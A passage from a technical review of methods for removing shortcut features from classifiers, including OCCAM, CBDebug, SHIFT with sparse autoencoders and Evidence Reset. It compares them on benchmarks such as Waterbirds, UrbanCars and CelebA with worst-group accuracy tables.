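The experiment should also be repeated with the background as the class and the bird as the shortcut. If the concepts identified birds well in every group but contained too little information to identify backgrounds, this would suggest that the learner's built-in choices favour objects over scenery, which would be useful for tasks about objects. If the concepts worked for both tasks when the groups were balanced, they would contain the background, and any protection against it would have to come from the final classifier.

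## Removing shortcut concepts after they have been learned

If a learner cannot be relied on to omit the shortcut, one can let it learn everything and then discard the unwanted part. The images alone do not show which part to discard, so that information has to come from elsewhere. Vitry and colleagues used a classifier's mistakes. Other methods use object outlines, human judgement, language models or the name of a broader category.

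### Classifying only the main object

In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) present OCCAM, a three-step method that discards the background before the classifier receives the image.

1. A model divides the image into regions, ideally one for each object.
2. For each region, OCCAM replaces everything else with grey, crops the picture around the region and passes it to CLIP. CLIP compares the result with the names of the classes, so it needs no training on the biased images.
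3. OCCAM chooses one region as the main object and outputs the prediction for that region.

Rubinstein and colleagues compared two ways of finding the regions. FT-Dinosaur uses slots and learns to divide images into regions without being given outlines. HQES, a segmentation model, learned from about 151,000 images with outlined objects. In computer-generated scenes with 11 to 23 objects, the average overlap with the true outlines was 63.8% for HQES and 29.9% for FT-Dinosaur.

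HQES also gave better classification results. The table shows worst-group accuracy for UrbanCars and Waterbirds, and accuracy with random backgrounds for ImageNet-9.

| Input to CLIP | How OCCAM chose the region | UrbanCars | Waterbirds | ImageNet-9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | – | 87.2% | 83.6% | 91.9% |
| Region from slots | With the true label | 98.4% | 92.1% | 93.8% |
| Region from segmentation | With the true label | 100% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
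| Region from slots | Without the true label | 95.2% | 83.8% | 84.0% |
| Region from segmentation | Without the true label | 95.2% | 86.8% | 88.6% |

OCCAM obtained the best results by choosing the region for which CLIP gave the correct class the highest probability, which requires knowing the correct class. Rubinstein and colleagues use this method to test the quality of the regions and do not propose it for practical use. With two classes, it gives the right answer whenever CLIP classifies at least one region correctly. If an image had five regions and CLIP guessed at random for each, the method would still be right 97% of the time. On Waterbirds, knowing the true label seems to have inflated the result very little, because choosing the bird by its true outline gave 96.7%. In a sample of 100 images from that dataset, the method chose something other than the bird in only five.

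Without the true label, OCCAM chooses the region about which five CLIP models are most certain on average. This reduces the improvement on Waterbirds from 12.4 points to 3.2, and makes the result on ImageNet-9 3.3 points worse than using the whole image. Choosing the region about which a single CLIP model is most confident lowers accuracy on Waterbirds to 78.6%, also below the whole-image result. One likely reason is that a classifier can be very confident about a shortcut. If CLIP associates water with gulls, it may be more confident about a region of open water than about a partly hidden bird.

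On ordinary ImageNet photographs, choosing regions with the true label distinguished objects from backgrounds about as well as choosing them without it. Good performance on these photographs evidently does not ensure that a method chooses the right region when a shortcut is present.

### Asking people which concepts to delete

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, asked people to judge the concepts in two kinds of bottleneck. PIP-Net learns recurring image patches and uses 100 to 200 of them. The post-hoc bottleneck compares CLIP's representation of an image with a long list of words, and its final layer uses about 10 to 30 of those words.

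Six computer science students marked the concepts they considered irrelevant to the task in Waterbirds and in MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs where the shortcut is the indoor or outdoor surroundings. The instructions explained shortcut learning and mentioned that the word list included some likely shortcuts, so the students knew what to look for.

Two students judged each trained model. For Waterbirds, their average agreement was 97.9% on the image patches but only 51.4% on the words. For MetaShift, it was 82.4% on the patches and 44.8% on the words. The table shows how the students' choices affected worst-group accuracy.

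| | PIP-Net, Waterbirds | PIP-Net, MetaShift | Post-hoc, Waterbirds | Post-hoc, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| After deletion | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
| After deletion and ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| After deletion and CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone helped PIP-Net slightly and harmed the post-hoc bottleneck. Enouen and Galhotra give two reasons why deletion can fail: the remaining concepts may still carry information about the background, and a model that relied heavily on the deleted concepts may have learned to make little use of the others. Enouen and Galhotra suspect deletion worked less well for the post-hoc bottleneck because that model used so few concepts.

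Ordinary retraining can bring the shortcut back. In one example, the original post-hoc bottleneck used words such as "beach", "harbor" and "forest". After these words were deleted and the model was retrained on the same biased images, it used "water" and "bamboo" instead. The students had judged only the words the model was using at the time, while other background words remained on the list.

### Retraining on reweighted images

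CBDebug, the retraining method of Enouen and Galhotra, uses the deleted concepts to weaken the correlation in the training data. For each image, it records the activations *v* of the concepts that a student marked. It then makes a copy of the pairs (*y*, *v*) in which it shuffles the class labels *y*, so that the labels no longer depend on the marked concepts. A small classifier η estimates the probability that a given pair comes from the shuffled copy, and the image receives the weight

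*u* = η(*y*, *v*) / (1 − η(*y*, *v*)).

Waterbirds on land become more common when the labels are shuffled, so images of them receive large weights. CBDebug also adds marked concepts to images with small weights, for example by blending bamboo into a picture of a waterbird on water.

The method therefore needs coverage, as CoBalT does. One student's choices gave average weights of 7.1 for waterbirds on land and 2.9 for landbirds on water. Making bird type and background independent would require weights of about 14.7 and 5.2. With the actual weights, roughly 60% of the waterbirds but only 12% of the landbirds are on water, so the background still helps predict the label.

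The results for the post-hoc bottleneck on Waterbirds also vary widely, with a standard deviation of 16 points. Reweighting without the added concepts gave 55.6% there, slightly more than the full method. The improvement for PIP-Net is smaller but more consistent. Learning from Failure reached 75.4% with PIP-Net without any human judgement, four points less than CBDebug.

Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with the language model GPT-3.5-turbo. Its instructions defined a concept as spurious if it was not a physical attribute of the object and might correlate with the label only because of dataset bias. The model deleted more words than the students did. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 2.5% with deletion alone and 58.3% with CBDebug. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, while average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

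### Removing gender from a profession classifier

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach with sparse autoencoders on language models. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using the representations of Pythia-70M, a small language model. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their procedure, SHIFT, removes gender from the classifier in four steps.

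1. Estimate which autoencoder units contribute to the classifier's correct predictions. There were 67.
2. Have a person inspect the texts that activate each unit most strongly and the words whose probability the unit affects. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of the units irrelevant to profession.
3. Set these units to zero.
4. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same biased biographies.

The result was tested on biographies of equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. On this set, the predictions of a classifier that ignored gender would match gender half the time.

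| | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After deletion | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After deletion and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Retraining provides good evidence that SHIFT removed most of the gender information the classifier could easily use. Gender still matched profession perfectly in the retraining data, so retraining could have restored the shortcut. Instead, the classifier's agreement with gender fell slightly. Some gender information may remain, since profession might have been easier to detect by then. A probe trained to predict gender from the edited activations would test this directly.

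SHIFT uses gender labels only to measure the result. When Marks and colleagues instead used them to choose 55 units to remove, accuracy on profession was the same as SHIFT's, but worst-group accuracy was only 62.9%. Individual neurons were far less suitable, because almost none were interpretable and removing 55 chosen with gender labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 41.5%.

Finding the relevant units can take a lot of computation in larger models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates the connections between units by sparse linear regression on recorded activations, which avoids intervening on each connection. On a task that tests generalisation to new data, it reports similar accuracy to earlier methods with much less computation. Someone still has to decide which units are irrelevant to the task.

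### Scoring removal automatically

Inspecting units by hand is too slow for comparing many autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) automates SHIFT by selecting the units most closely linked to the unwanted attribute and having a language model check whether they are interpretable. Scores with and without this check correlated at 0.81, so the check made little difference to how the autoencoders compared.

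*Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the spurious-correlation-removal score, which builds on this work. A probe learns to predict gender, and the units that contribute most to its predictions are set to zero in the profession classifier. The score reflects how much this improves the classifier's accuracy on balanced data. A high score means that the autoencoder has put much of the gender information in units that can be deleted without losing much information about profession.

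Unlike manual SHIFT, this procedure needs gender labels to choose the units. The score therefore measures how well an autoencoder separates a known shortcut, not whether anyone could find an unknown one. The same is true of an experiment in *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which used balanced data with gender labels to choose which units to delete. Its autoencoders, trained to specialise in rare concepts, improved accuracy at predicting profession by 1.7%.

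*On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) describes a version of the score that involves deleting either gender units to improve accuracy on profession or profession units to improve accuracy on gender, depending on which accuracy is lower at the start. As with birds and habitats, the task determines which concepts to delete.

Recent results depend on the language model and on how many units are active at once. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires the directions each unit uses to read and write activations to have an inner product of one. On Pythia 160M, this improved the removal score at every sparsity level tested. On the larger Gemma 2 2B, ordinary training was slightly better when about 110 units or fewer were active per input, and the new method was better above that. The paper suggests that the advantage grows as the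 autoencoder becomes more selective, but on Gemma the advantage appeared when more units were active, which means the autoencoder was less selective.

### Naming the category or its parts

The SupER method of Liu and colleagues, described earlier, keeps only the features that CLIP links to the name of a broader category, such as "bird". To separate these features from the rest, it trains a second classifier to rely on the other regions of the image, then discards that classifier.

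SupER is most useful when the test set contains combinations absent from training, where group labels cannot help balance the missing groups. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 82.9% on the six versions of Spawrious, compared with 64.9% for ordinary training and 68.3% for group DRO. It reached 71.4% on the hardest of four versions of MetaShift, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training. CLIP's heatmaps sometimes highlight the wrong region. Using several phrases for the category lowered accuracy on Spawrious by about 2.5 points on average.

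Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, use more specific descriptions. A language model lists visual concepts for each class, such as "long beak" and "wings" for a bird, and a segmentation model outlines them in the training images. The method then fine-tunes a classifier so that its own heatmap Φ is high inside the outlined area *M* and low outside it. The two main losses are

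−mean over *p* in *M* of log Φ(*p*), and −mean over *p* outside *M* of log(1 − Φ(*p*)),

where *p* is a position in the image. A third loss discourages the classifier from changing its original predictions.

Fine-tuning used only 1,500 images. For one standard network, accuracy rose from 16.1% to 26.1% on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from varied angles and against varied backgrounds, it rose from 35.1% to 42.3%. Outlining whole objects instead of naming their parts gave 24.1% on ImageNet-A and 41.7% on ObjectNet. It is unclear whether naming the parts helps more, because the method's own result for this network on ImageNet-A ranges from 24.1% to 27.8% across the experiments.

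The lists of concepts can also include the shortcut. Elisha and colleagues give "water" as an example of useful evidence for "duck". Their method keeps a concept only if it appears in at least 15% of the images of its class, but a background that usually accompanies the class easily meets this requirement. They also check how well the concepts cover the object, but this check excluded no further concepts. On Waterbirds, such a list could train the classifier to use the water.

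### Shortcuts on the object itself

Outlining the object does not remove a shortcut that is part of it. OCCAM would keep the digit together with its colour in coloured MNIST, and the whole face in CelebA. The category "person" does not separate hair colour from gender either. Under the theory behind SupER, a model should use all features related to the category when it is unclear which one determines the label.

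Removing the background can also leave a large gap in accuracy without revealing its cause. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals in common surroundings, such as polar bears on snow, and in less common ones, where CLIP's accuracy was 15.0 points lower. After Rubinstein and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, using the true label to choose the animal, the gap was still 8.5 points. They conclude that the photographs with less common surroundings are simply harder to classify. But lighting or the animal's pose could also be related to the surroundings, and both remain visible without the background.

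Judging concepts individually can in principle separate features that share a region. The SHIFT experiment separated gender from profession this way in text. In CelebA, the post-hoc bottleneck at first used "male face" to recognise dark hair. After CBDebug, "male face" was no longer among its five most important concepts, which now included "granite", "mirror" and "house". These names have no obvious connection to hair and do not show whether the units respond to gender. In the CelebA classifier that Vitry and colleagues studied, no single concept represented gender, so there would have been no obvious concept to delete.

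### Shortcuts nobody can name

A person can delete a concept only after recognising it as irrelevant. In SHIFT, the person inspects every unit that matters to the classifier, so nobody needs to know the shortcut in advance. This worked for gender, which is easy to recognise from example texts. It would be much less likely to work for the nearly invisible traces of JPEG compression that Stojnić and colleagues studied. These traces also remain in the object's pixels after OCCAM removes the background, and a word such as "bird" does not exclude them.

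A shortcut can also lie outside the concepts, in the part of the activations that an autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Inspecting the units will not reveal such a shortcut. Marks and colleagues note that the parts of a model their autoencoders do not capture remain uninterpretable.

Elisha and colleagues warn that language models' lists of concepts may be imprecise or incomplete in specialised fields, such as medical or satellite imaging, and recommend lists written by experts. But an expert who can list the signs of a disease may not know which scanner artefact happens to predict it in the training data.

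### Several shortcuts at once

Isolating the main object can remove several shortcuts at once. In UrbanCars, keeping only the car removes both the background and the object beside it. This is probably why OCCAM still reached 95.2% on UrbanCars without the true label.

Removing several shortcuts is harder when some overlap with the object. The ISIC collection of skin photographs has seven known shortcuts, including rulers, ink markings, dark corners, hair and gel bubbles. An outline of the lesion would exclude a ruler beside it but not hair or bubbles on top of it. With a language model as the judge, CBDebug raised the area under the ROC curve from 39.3% to 58.0%, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Deleting the shortcut concepts and retraining in the ordinary way gave 37.7%.

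Enouen and Galhotra also assume that a concept is either relevant or irrelevant for the whole task. Their method cannot keep a concept for one class and remove it for another. This would matter if "water" were a core feature of one class and a shortcut for a different one.

### Cues that spread through the network

Even when people know exactly where a shortcut is, deleting it from a late layer may not remove its effect. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, compared how a classifier processes an image with and without a visual cue, such as the background in Waterbirds. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's position with those from the image without the cue. They measured the effect as

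*W* = (*z*(original) − *z*(replaced)) / (*z*(original) − *z*(without cue)),

where *z* is the score of the class that the network originally predicted. If *W* is 1, replacing the activations has the same effect as removing the cue from the image. If *W* is 0, the replacement has no effect on the score.

In 86% to 93% of the cases examined on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, *W* became low at some layer and stayed low for several layers. This typically happened around 60% of the way through the network, when information about the cue had usually already spread to other positions.

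In late layers, deleting the concept "water" from the patches that show the lake may leave information about the lake in the patches that show the bird. A concept learned from these layers could therefore still respond to the background, even if its top patches all show birds.

For each image, Wang and Lu's method, Evidence Reset, chooses a layer before the point where the cue's effect becomes hard to remove. It then reconstructs the activations at the cue's position from the surrounding ones. The table shows worst-group accuracy, averaged over two kinds of network.

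| | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
| Cue edited out of the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Activations replaced at the best fixed layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |
| Group DRO | 91.0% | 68.9% |

Evidence Reset needs an outline of the cue in every test image, as well as training images with and without the cue. It therefore works only if someone has already identified the shortcut and can locate it.

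Editing the cue out of the image worked less well than Evidence Reset. The network's predictions for the edited images differed from those for the clean images that Wang and Lu used as a reference, so the edits probably left traces of the cue or added new artefacts.

Removing the background's pixels can still work better than leaving them visible and marking the object. Rubinstein and colleagues also tested AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that receives the whole image and a mask showing where to focus. With the same segmentation model and the true label to choose the region, AlphaCLIP reached 89.1% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 96.0% for CLIP with the background replaced by grey.
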